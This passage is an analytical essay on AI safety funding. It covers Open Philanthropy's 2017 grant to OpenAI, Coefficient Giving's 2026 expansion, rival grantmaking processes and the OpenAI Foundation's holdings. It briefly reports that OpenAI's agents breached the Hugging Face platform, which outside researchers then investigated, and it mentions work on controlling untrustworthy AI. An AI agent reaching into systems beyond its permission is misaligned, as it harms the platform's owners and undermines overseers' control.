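The second commenter was right about the pledges. OpenAI reported that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, a co-founder, and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). Musk has since testified that he gave about $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If the total from other donors includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million, the grant supplied more than a fifth of what the nonprofit raised. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses,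 so one instalment of the grant would have covered nearly a third of that year's expenses.

This weakens the idea that the money was a token payment for an endorsement. It also makes the other criticism more serious, because a funder that feared advanced AI was paying for a large part of an organisation trying to build it.

Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the book *Empire of AI*, traces much of OpenAI's commercial success to projects that began as safety research. These include scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. The chapter does not discuss the grant, but if Hao is right, Karnofsky could have fully succeeded in getting OpenAI to do more safety research and still have helped it build stronger products sooner.

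### Would OpenAI have managed without it?

The grant's defenders reply that OpenAI already existed and would have found the money elsewhere. One of them, who had reviewed the grant with Karnofsky, thought that without it OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019. The original donors might also have given more. In either case, the grant did little to speed up AI, and it may even have delayed OpenAI's search for investors.

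A critic answered with a comparison to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each million dollars pays for one experiment, and each experiment has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. With *n* experiments, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If OpenAI could count on the full $1 billion, its chance was above 99.99% with or without the grant. If it had $105 million without the grant and $135 million with it, the grant raised its chance from 65% to 74%. These odds are invented, and the example assumes that nobody would have replaced the missing $30 million. It still shows that the unpaid pledges matter, because the less money OpenAI actually had, the harder it is to treat the grant as harmless.

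Karnofsky discussed the criticism in a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He saw the grant as a separate question, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He disagreed that it had done more harm than good, but added, "but I don't know". His overall verdict on the grant is garbled in the published transcript. He did not name any decision at OpenAI that his presence had changed.

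That omission is weak evidence that he changed nothing. Directors owe their organisations confidentiality, and much of their influence comes from raising questions early or discouraging proposals that never reach a vote. Outsiders can give very little weight to a second-hand report that one of the funder's staff knew of positive changes but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement.

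### The turn to profit

OpenAI's leaders began discussing a for-profit structure in the grant's first year. They considered giving Musk a majority interest in a new subsidiary and the right to appoint four of its twelve directors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk's lawyers later quoted a diary entry from November 2017 in which Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that the group "truly" wanted a for-profit company. OpenAI responded by publishing more of the notes, which show the founders discussing what to do if Musk started a similar project at Tesla.

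OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 (DW, 2026). The nonprofit's board controlled it, and OpenAI capped investors' profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant.

Karnofsky was on the board throughout this period. Supporters of the grant could credit him with helping to keep the nonprofit in control, while critics could blame him for accepting the change at all. No public record of his role settles the question. But once OpenAI could raise billions from investors, it had much less reason to worry about losing a philanthropic donor.

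### The end of the seat

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after about four years. He had a conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. People have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her, but the grant's published terms did not mention a right to choose his successor.

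Some people who think the grant was reasonable regard losing the board seat, just before OpenAI became far more important, as the real mistake. Open Philanthropy had paid for influence that it could not keep. A three-year grant could hardly have bought a permanent seat. But the plan relied heavily on one person with close family ties to OpenAI's staff, and it was possible to see that this was fragile without predicting that Anthropic would be founded.

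### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were to lead the work. One supporter of the 2017 grant took the promise as evidence that the grant had worked.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured by that date. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity at once and its total capacity had then grown 4.2-fold a year, the reserved part would have been 4.8% of the total after one year and about 0.06% after four. That is roughly the growth rate of the largest training runs.

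OpenAI does not seem to have kept even that promise. Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with it told reporters that it never received its promised share. Karnofsky had left two years before the promise was made, so it would be unfair to blame him for the failure, but for the same reason the promise was never strong evidence of his influence.

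### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Tasha McCauley, who had served alongside Karnofsky, and Toner were among the four. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Both gave evidence about OpenAI when Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

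The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because OpenAI could not function without its staff and Microsoft was offering to hire them. Open Philanthropy had made its grant in the hope that a seat on the board would give it some influence over OpenAI's direction, but by 2023 even a majority of the board had less influence than Open Philanthropy had hoped for.

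A fair judgement of the grant has to consider the odds beforehand as well as the outcome of this episode. Traders on prediction markets at the time thought Altman might well stay out. If he had, many of the same critics would probably now regard placing safety-minded people on OpenAI's board as one of the most effective things the field had done. But neither Toner nor McCauley held a seat that the grant had bought, so even that result would have been only indirect evidence in the grant's favour.

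### The 2025 restructuring

In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. The nonprofit's board lost sole control of the for-profit, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the verdict in Musk's case. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a large stake and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The New York Times now values the Foundation at $167 billion and ranks it as the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

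Musk claimed that the restructuring breached a charitable trust. In May 2026 an advisory jury rejected the claims because he had brought them too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its early donors. Open Philanthropy had even less to enforce, since its published grant terms set no conditions on OpenAI's future structure.

### What one would need to know

The grant was good only if Karnofsky's influence and whatever Open Philanthropy learned outweighed the combined harm from any speeding up of AI and any misplaced trust in OpenAI, plus the good that $30 million could have done elsewhere. Most of the facts needed to judge this are private or unknowable.

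| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| What did Karnofsky change? | His plans for the role and a general claim that it had benefits |
| How much would OpenAI have raised without the grant? | Approximate donation totals, and one defender's view that others would have filled the gap |
| Did the money speed up AI? | The size of the grant relative to OpenAI's budget, but no measured effect |
| Did the endorsement draw people or donors to OpenAI? | Many safety researchers worked there, but few have said whether the grant influenced them |
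| What did Open Philanthropy learn? | Very little that it has tied to the partnership |
| What else could the money have done? | Its other grants, and its estimates of how much more some groups could use |

The last row counts less against the grant than it may seem to, because MIRI could have used only a small part of the money. The realistic alternative was to save most of it for later.

The other questions involve effects of very different sizes. One defender of the grant suggested that it would be an excellent trade to speed up the AI race by 0.001% if that made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic replied that a 0.1% speed-up might outweigh the same gain. Nobody has measured either quantity, so people who agree about everything that happened can still reach opposite conclusions about the grant.

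Open Philanthropy could answer the first question much better than outsiders could. In 2017 it planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, if it considered renewing the grant. It intended to ask whether the partnership had made "concrete differences" to what OpenAI did. It has published no such review. Confidentiality would have limited what it could report about board meetings, but it could still have said whether it would make the same grant again and what it would want in exchange.

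On the public evidence, Open Philanthropy's original reasoning was better than its critics often acknowledge. It correctly identified a young nonprofit that would become one of the most important organisations in AI, and took a chance to influence it early. But the terms were poor, because Open Philanthropy provided a substantial part of OpenAI's early funding and had no formal say once Karnofsky stepped down.

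### Judgements in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and discussed trust in AI companies that July, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that many people felt "duped and burned" by OpenAI, and guessed that it had somewhat lived up to perhaps 40% of the promises it made as a nonprofit. Karnofsky said he had opinions about OpenAI but declined to discuss it. His marriage gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, so anything he said would have been hard to take as neutral. 80,000 Hours disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.

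He warned more generally that anyone who trusts an AI company because of a governance mechanism will be disappointed. He recommended looking at the company's whole record of decisions, or else not trusting any AI company. He took this position even though his organisation had once paid for a seat on a nonprofit board. He still accepts the broader idea behind the grant, that some ways of reducing risk are open only to people at a leading AI company, and he now works at one.

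His former organisation also pays for outside scrutiny. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, somewhat more than the OpenAI grant before adjusting for inflation. An outside investigator has no vote on OpenAI's decisions, but it can publish its findings, so a funder can check its effect more easily.

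In September 2026 Paul Christiano, one of Karnofsky's two housemates in the 2017 disclosure, joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Dmytro Syzov, 2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think OpenAI, or the industry in general, was on track to make the risk acceptable, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

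Christiano's reasons for taking the seat are similar to those for the 2017 grant, but there is no sign that he needed a donation to get it. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results" and said that he was not endorsing it by joining.

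## Coefficient Giving in 2026: one funder and a billion dollars

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than it committed in all of 2025 and more than eleven times what it awarded OpenAI in 2017. Its staff now direct over half of the field's philanthropic money, and they usually seek out grantees instead of waiting for applications.

### Growth since 2024

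Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. Fieldbuilding means training people and setting up the organisations they will work in. Biosecurity funding is counted separately and had passed $150 million by September, so the billion in Manifund's table seems to be for AI.

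Some of the commitments made in 2026 are spread over several years. Two of the largest are more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Together they add about $138 million to the 2026 total but only about $58 million a year to what the two groups can spend, so actual spending is probably growing more slowly than total commitments.

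Outsiders cannot check the totals grant by grant. By November, Manifund could find only about $287 million of 2026 grants in the two relevant lists of the public database, less than the funder reported for August alone. Several of the year's largest grants were missing.

The size of the increase seems to have surprised even Coefficient Giving. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, Alexander Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time creating organisations that could use more money later. By September, the funder expected to almost triple its commitments.

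Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for the hurry. Its leaders now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, partly because of how well AI agents write code and how fast the leading AI companies' revenue is growing. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready for it. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient Giving's leaders value a dollar today more than a dollar in two years.

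The two reasons carry different risks. If transformative AI takes much longer than expected, only part of the money would be wasted, because Coefficient Giving considers most of its work worth doing anyway. But if the new donors do not appear, groups that have doubled or tripled in size will have nobody else to pay their staff.

### Faster decisions and larger grants

A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after its first conversation with him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of the funder's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

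It has also begun asking for larger plans. Its staff encourage strong grantees to budget more for computing power and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

Fast approval makes sense when delays do more harm than an occasional bad grant, but it also means that fewer people check for mistakes and each mistake can do more harm. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a small American advocacy group, complained that none of the five main AI safety funders applied formal written criteria to most applications for AI governance work. The group's head had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as they had promised. The group depended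 on such donors, so its head had an interest in the matter.

The comparison with housing is imperfect because AI safety has no output as easy to count as apartments. The critic accepted this but argued that grantmakers who never see clear results have more need to write down what they are looking for, because they cannot improve by trial and error. A short statement of what a grant should achieve, and by when, would hardly slow down a 12-day approval, and it would give the one remaining approver something definite to check.

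### The dispute about evaluations

Late in 2024, an outside analyst spent a few hours sorting the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database, mostly by their names. The analyst found $28 million for technical safety research that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). Funding for other technical safety research had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The analyst worried that the field would learn exactly how and when dangerous systems emerge but be unable to stop anyone from building them.

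The $28 million is far below the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for 2024, mainly because the larger figure also includes security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving reports $46 million for technical research alone in 2024, which is still $18 million more than the $28 million. A staff member explained at the time that the year had two months left and that the website did not yet list every approved grant.

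These later figures weaken the analyst's finding but do not overturn it. Evaluations received about $19 million of the $28 million, leaving $9 million for everything else. If that $9 million was 80% less than in 2022, the 2022 figure was about $45 million. The assumption most favourable to the funder is that the missing $18 million all went to other kinds of research. Research other than evaluations would then have received $27 million, a fall of 40%.

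The staff member agreed that much of the year's money had gone to evaluations, because Open Philanthropy had asked for proposals on that subject, but disputed that evaluations lead to no action. The staff member argued that companies and governments may put more effort into safeguards, which cost money, once a test shows what a model can do and how quickly models are improving. That is plausible, but it depends on somebody acting on the results. Evaluations also don't provide the safeguards, so a field that spent two-thirds of its research money on evaluations would be good at detecting risks but have few ways to reduce them.

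The balance has probably shifted since then, although there seems to be no published breakdown by type of research for 2026. In 2025 technical research received $157 million across more than 200 grants. Its share of the funder's AI safety commitments rose from 27% to 45%, if the letter and the September update use the same categories. Berger attributes the increase to a request for proposals that covered several research directions, and to better models that made safety experiments easier.

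For 2026, the best evidence comes from the four large grants that the September update describes.

| Recipient | Amount, $ million | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | Alignment theory and experiments |
| Redwood Research | more than 70 | Controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy |
| Epoch AI | 68 | Benchmarks, data and the economics of AI |
| Tsimerman's institute | 10 | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety |

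Epoch AI, the only one of the four that mainly measures AI, receives about 22% of the $308 million. The true share for evaluations could be quite different, because the funder chose which grants to describe and these four make up less than a third of the expected total. Still, the 2024 complaint no longer applies to the largest grants.

### Benchmarks that may speed up AI

Another critic objected that some benchmark grants paid for progress in AI itself. Open Philanthropy had given Princeton University $1,045,620 for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan to benchmark AI agents on software engineering. It had also given Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a project led by Graham Neubig to benchmark them on the online work of engineers, managers and accountants. Both professors also developed agents. Neubig had co-founded a company whose main project was an open-source agent meant to complete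 software tasks by itself.

Open Philanthropy had foreseen the problem. Max Nadeau, one of its grantmakers, told applicants in a webinar that testing what current models could do might require building a capable agent, but that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. A commenter who was mildly sceptical of the grants also defended them, arguing that the money was hard to divert because a funder could easily check whether a professor had delivered a good benchmark. The commenter added that developers who wanted a benchmark to aim at would probably find another of similar quality.

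The commenter's second point is fairly persuasive. Companies were already competing to build agents that write software, and they had good reason to measure their own progress. Two grants worth about $1.6 million can't have changed that much. But the same argument weakens the case for the grants, since a benchmark that companies would have built anyway adds little to public knowledge. The benefit depends on whether academics tested agents more honestly or more openly than the companies did.

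### Why strong organisations still lack money

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, advertised for more grantmakers. He expected each new hire to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. He had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

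Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants when the organisation was still Open Philanthropy, had already admitted that a lack of grantmakers was holding back its technical funding. He added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has also evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the shortage hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, though he said he had not thought the list through. The Fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that if judging grants is too hard for temporary evaluators,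 the Fund must be doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group might need money even if his colleagues thought well of it:

- The group wants several funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough good per dollar to meet the funder's standard.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and the funder cannot reassess every grantee every few months.
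- It is waiting for a renewal or an increase, and nobody has time to investigate.

He also suspected that Alexander sometimes didn't know a group had just received a large grant. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

Only the last two reasons are about staff. If Coefficient Giving doubled its workforce, some groups would still want independence from it and some projects would still fall below its standard. The staff shortage is therefore real but explains less of the problem than the advertisement implied.

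Muehlhauser had a better answer to Alexander's dilemma. He said the new grantmakers, at least on his team, would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field, designing an organisation to fill each one and recruiting a founder. This takes much longer per grant than choosing among applications. Temporary evaluators may be good at deciding whether a well-known group deserves another year's money but poor at starting a new one. If so, they could still help with the queue of renewals, and Muehlhauser did not explain why Coefficient Giving would not use them for that.

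The job requirements caused confusion too. Alexander had heard from Julian Hazell, one of Muehlhauser's colleagues, that the funder wanted people with about six years' experience. Muehlhauser disagreed and named four people he had hired early in their careers, including Hazell. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

In September, Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its impact and said it was hiring aggressively. By mid-October, according to Manifund, its careers page listed no open roles, although people could still register their interest. It may have finished a round of hiring. With 43 people on its AI teams, it would commit about $23 million per person in 2026.

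### Resolution: $160 million in six weeks

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation first called Sequent. Resolution brings together the research group Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, including the Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. It had confirmation of the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The grant is larger than Coefficient Giving's total technical safety funding in 2025.

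Resolution's founders think AI companies mostly fix problems after they see them. A company trains a model, observes bad behaviour and adjusts the training. This gives little reason to expect good behaviour in untested situations. Resolution wants such reasons before anyone trains a superintelligent system.

One of its approaches uses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can find the better answer. Researchers would try to prove that, under stated assumptions, the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if training runs long enough and uses enough data. But the training that developers can afford might never reach the safe outcome the proof describes. Singular learning theory, Timaeus's specialty, describes mathematically what neural networks learn and when, and it might show whether practical training gets there. Resolution hopes that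 partial successes in different areas will fill each other's gaps in this way. It also plans to use AI heavily for proofs and experiments, and admits that all of its approaches could fail.

The grant guarantees a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The base alone would pay for 60 people for four years, at $450,000 per person per year including computing.

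Splitting the money limits the loss if Resolution cannot grow. But hiring and computing needs only show whether it can spend the money, so a group that hired 80 excellent people and learned nothing could qualify for the full amount. Tying the extra money to results would have been difficult because theoretical work may take years to produce any, and researchers with a target to meet might choose easier problems. Coefficient Giving could still have asked outside experts to review the work before releasing the $52 million, but neither side has announced such a review.

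The amount was large even compared with Resolution's own plans. Its founders had planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and more than ten times as much if the early work went well. They expect much of the benefit to come from automated research, which needs a lot of computing power, and they think a large organisation can more easily afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models. They also wanted to stay outside those companies so that they could speak out if they found that alignment was harder than people hoped.

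It is harder to say what the grant adds. Most of the founding researchers already worked on alignment, so the initial gain comes from better resources and closer cooperation, not from more people in the field. Resolution acknowledged that experienced researchers are scarce, that it may recruit people who would otherwise found other groups, and that it has little room for beginners who need close supervision. Part of the grant will fund research elsewhere, which may partly offset these problems.

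### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund has used the Resolution grant to argue that early donors deserve more credit and more money to give away. Besides the $143,000 that came through Manifund, Timaeus received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant and treated the result as the return on a startup investment:

(20% × $160 million) / $599,700 = 53

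On this reckoning the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme had given away.

The division is correct, but the inputs are doubtful. The 20% is a guess, though Manifund calls it conservative because about half of the founding team came from Timaeus. Counting only the $108 million that is certain would reduce the return to 36.

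There is also an error in the comparison with startups. Manifund assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself each year. Every time a company sells new shares, however, the earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Timaeus raised money again in 2024 and 2025 before the Resolution grant in 2026. If it had sold 20% in each of those three rounds, the first investors would have kept only about half of their original share:

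53 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 27

The early stake would then be worth $3.9 million, less than the programme's budget. Manifund's claim that this one grant would have paid for all the others is true only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% of itself each time.

Even a corrected figure would measure later fundraising, not safety. If Coefficient Giving had paid $320 million for the same people and plan, the return would have doubled with no change in the research. If Resolution finds nothing useful, the return will still be 53. A startup's price at least reflects what people expect to earn from it, while the price here reflects one funder's opinion, formed in six weeks.

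Manifund also picked this case because it turned out well, so the figure is weak evidence of what a typical early grant achieves. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, gave better evidence when he said that the early money let the group start months sooner. An earlier start is valuable if time is short, and a donor could compare it with what other early grants made possible without inventing a share price.

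### What it means to depend on one funder

Concentrating funding in one organisation has advantages. Coefficient Giving's staff have worked on AI safety grants longer than anyone else, and grantees tell them things that smaller donors never hear. A single funder can also commit $160 million in six weeks, which a dozen donors waiting for each other probably could not do.

The drawback is that its mistakes affect the whole field. If its grantmakers undervalue a line of research, people working on it have to compete for money from other donors. Resolution began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, though it hopes to raise money from others once it has results. Other donors also adjust their giving in response. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 evaluators wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that Good Ventures (Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation) is often happy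 for other donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support projects it won't fund. This spreads the money further but leaves the fully funded groups dependent on one funder.

Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give, according to Muehlhauser. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names it and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main organisations likely to channel new fortunes from AI. If so, Coefficient Giving could influence a larger share of funding decisions even as it provides a smaller share of the money.

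Berger warned in the March letter that funders can come to believe they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. He wanted staff to take more responsibility for whole problems while remaining open to what grantees know. Recruiting founders for organisations that the funder has designed makes this balance harder to keep, because founders recruited to carry out a plan are the least likely to question it.

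Another concern is independence from AI companies. Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. Berger sees such work as a natural job for philanthropy, since governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. But TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that much of the next wave of money will come from shares in the companies under investigation. If those shares fell, the budget for outside scrutiny would shrink too, so funders have good reason to build reserves while AI companies are valuable.

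### Letting several people decide

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts two ways of giving away a fortune. A donor can choose a foundation and mostly defer to its staff, as Tuna and Moskovitz do with Coefficient Giving. Or the donor can ask several people how each would spend every possible budget, let them argue, and give the most convincing ones the most money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used this second method, called the S-process, since 2019.

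The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its evaluators recommenders. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do as the grant gets larger. Software turns the curves into grants. The Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders advising one donor, Jaan Tallinn. In 2026, twelve recommenders advised two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz.

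The organisers estimated that the 2026 round would distribute $14 million to $28 million, but by mid-October the recommendations totalled $63.1 million for 114 organisations. The biggest surprise was the Freedom Track, which had its own three evaluators. The organisers expected it to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but according to Manifund it reached $31.2 million, more than twice the Main Track's $13.5 million. Such a swing shows that the donors respond to the arguments they hear, but it also means that applicants can hardly plan.

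*SFF is very suboptimal* is a participant's account of the round. The organisers had asked for 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to score interest in 150 to 200 applications within an hour, or roughly 20 seconds each. Some recommenders misunderstood the curves, including one who had drawn them so that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and who changed them after the writer objected. Decisions took five months. The writer still thought the Fund did substantially more good than harm, and guessed that its grants achieved more than half as much as a better system could have with the same money.

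Another recommender from the round endorsed all of the criticism, while the Fund disputed parts of it. It replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals, that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200, and that its faster "speculation grants" had already distributed more than $8 million in April and May. Around 40 people can make these grants, each from a personal budget of up to about $500,000.

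Having many evaluators did not remove central control either. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, refused to handle some grants its recommenders wanted because it thought the possible harm outweighed the benefit. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. The company had previously worked with these organisations or recommended funding for them, and it shares their individual answers only with its staff and donors. Some applicants may therefore have missed out on funding partly on the advice of rivals they cannot identify. The opinions are not binding, although the company at first told evaluators that the panel could veto grants. Its chief executive took responsibility for the mistake.

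Oliver Habryka designed Lightcone Commons to fix many of these problems. Applicants answer four questions, evaluators can skip subjects they don't know, and no funder can block another's grant. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) also proposes that donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose a donor giving away $3 million would support a project up to $100,000, and a donor giving away $1 million would support it up to $150,000. The larger donor pays $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller donor pays the other $25,000 plus the remaining $50,000. Under this arrangement, neither donor gains much by waiting for the other to pay.

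The platform also lets trusted people make immediate grants. If a project later wins money in a full round, the platform first repays the person who made the early grant. This rewards donors for moving quickly on projects that others will like, which was the aim of Manifund's startup comparison, without requiring anyone to estimate a "return".

Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) argues for the platform from his experience as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He had done the job four times and found that nobody could keep track of more than 200 applications at once. He was also about to become a paid evaluator for Lightcone Commons, where evaluators share up to 2% of the money given on their advice. That could be $900,000 in a first round of $45 million. The fee should attract better evaluators, but they also earn more when donors give more, which is a poor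 incentive in a field where some grants may do harm.

The following table compares the methods, with figures mostly from Manifund.

| | Who chooses | Money in 2026 | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its staff, usually two people per grant | More than $1 billion (forecast) | 12 days for one $10 million grant |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Twelve recommenders and two donors | $63 million in the main round | Five months |
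| Lightcone Commons | Donors, with advice from fifteen evaluators | About $45 million in the first round (forecast) | About two months |
| BlueDot Impact | Its staff | $9.2 million by November | Five days on average for its smallest grants |
| Manifund | Individual regrantors and donors | $7.1 million by November | Days |

Regranting, in which a donor gives other people budgets to spend as they choose, works best for small projects. By November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000. Making grants that small would be a poor use of time for someone responsible for $23 million a year. Coefficient Giving has partly accepted this, and in September it handed BlueDot its programme for people changing careers. Berger remains cautious about going further because moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's does not necessarily save work.

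Small funds are fragile as well. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) describes a new fund meant to make early, fast grants, including to projects that may fail, but it started with only about $0.9 million.

These alternatives diversify who makes funding decisions more than where the money comes from. Moskovitz also helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and Lightcone Commons, so a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down can now seek his money through other decision-makers. That is an improvement, but it would not help if he stopped giving.

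### Shares for the Against Malaria Foundation

Coefficient Giving also invests in companies, for instance when a business could make AI safer and a grant would not suit it. This creates a conflict of interest, because it also supports work on AI policy, and a new law could change the value of any AI company whose shares it owned.

In October, Coefficient Giving announced that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures would keep shares from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. If Coefficient Giving invested $10 million in a company and the shares tripled in value, the charity would have $30 million for nets and the funder would keep none of it. Coefficient Giving's policy staff could then support a law that hurt the company without costing their employer money. According to Manifund, the charity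 reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

Separately from the donations of shares, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell gave the same charity $276 million in cash in August for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving contributed $212 million of this (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

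Giving the shares away removes a direct financial motive, and the profits still do good. But it does not make the funder neutral about a company it chose to support, and it would not have removed the personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed when it funded OpenAI. It also leaves the charity holding shares whose value may depend on AI policy, so the charity should probably sell them as soon as it can.

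## The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's pledges: safety money from AI companies

Unlike Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation can't easily give away its shares in AI companies, because its wealth consists mainly of OpenAI shares and it is supposed to control the company. Anthropic has promised a large block of its shares to public causes, and its founders and staff have made separate pledges. These holdings are worth many times what private funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026, but very little of the money has visibly reached safety organisations so far.

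### What the OpenAI Foundation owns

Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives a higher total for the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. Most of the difference comes from those rights, which Olson's figure seems to leave out.

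The Foundation's largest pledge is $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for the research, institutions and defences that society needs to cope with AI. That is about 15% of its holdings, and the Foundation has set no deadline for spending it. In early 2026, its chair, Bret Taylor, forecast in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. This was to cover AI resilience, life sciences (including Alzheimer's research), jobs and the economy, and community programmes (including local arts groups), so only part of it would go to safety work.

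### Four areas of resilience

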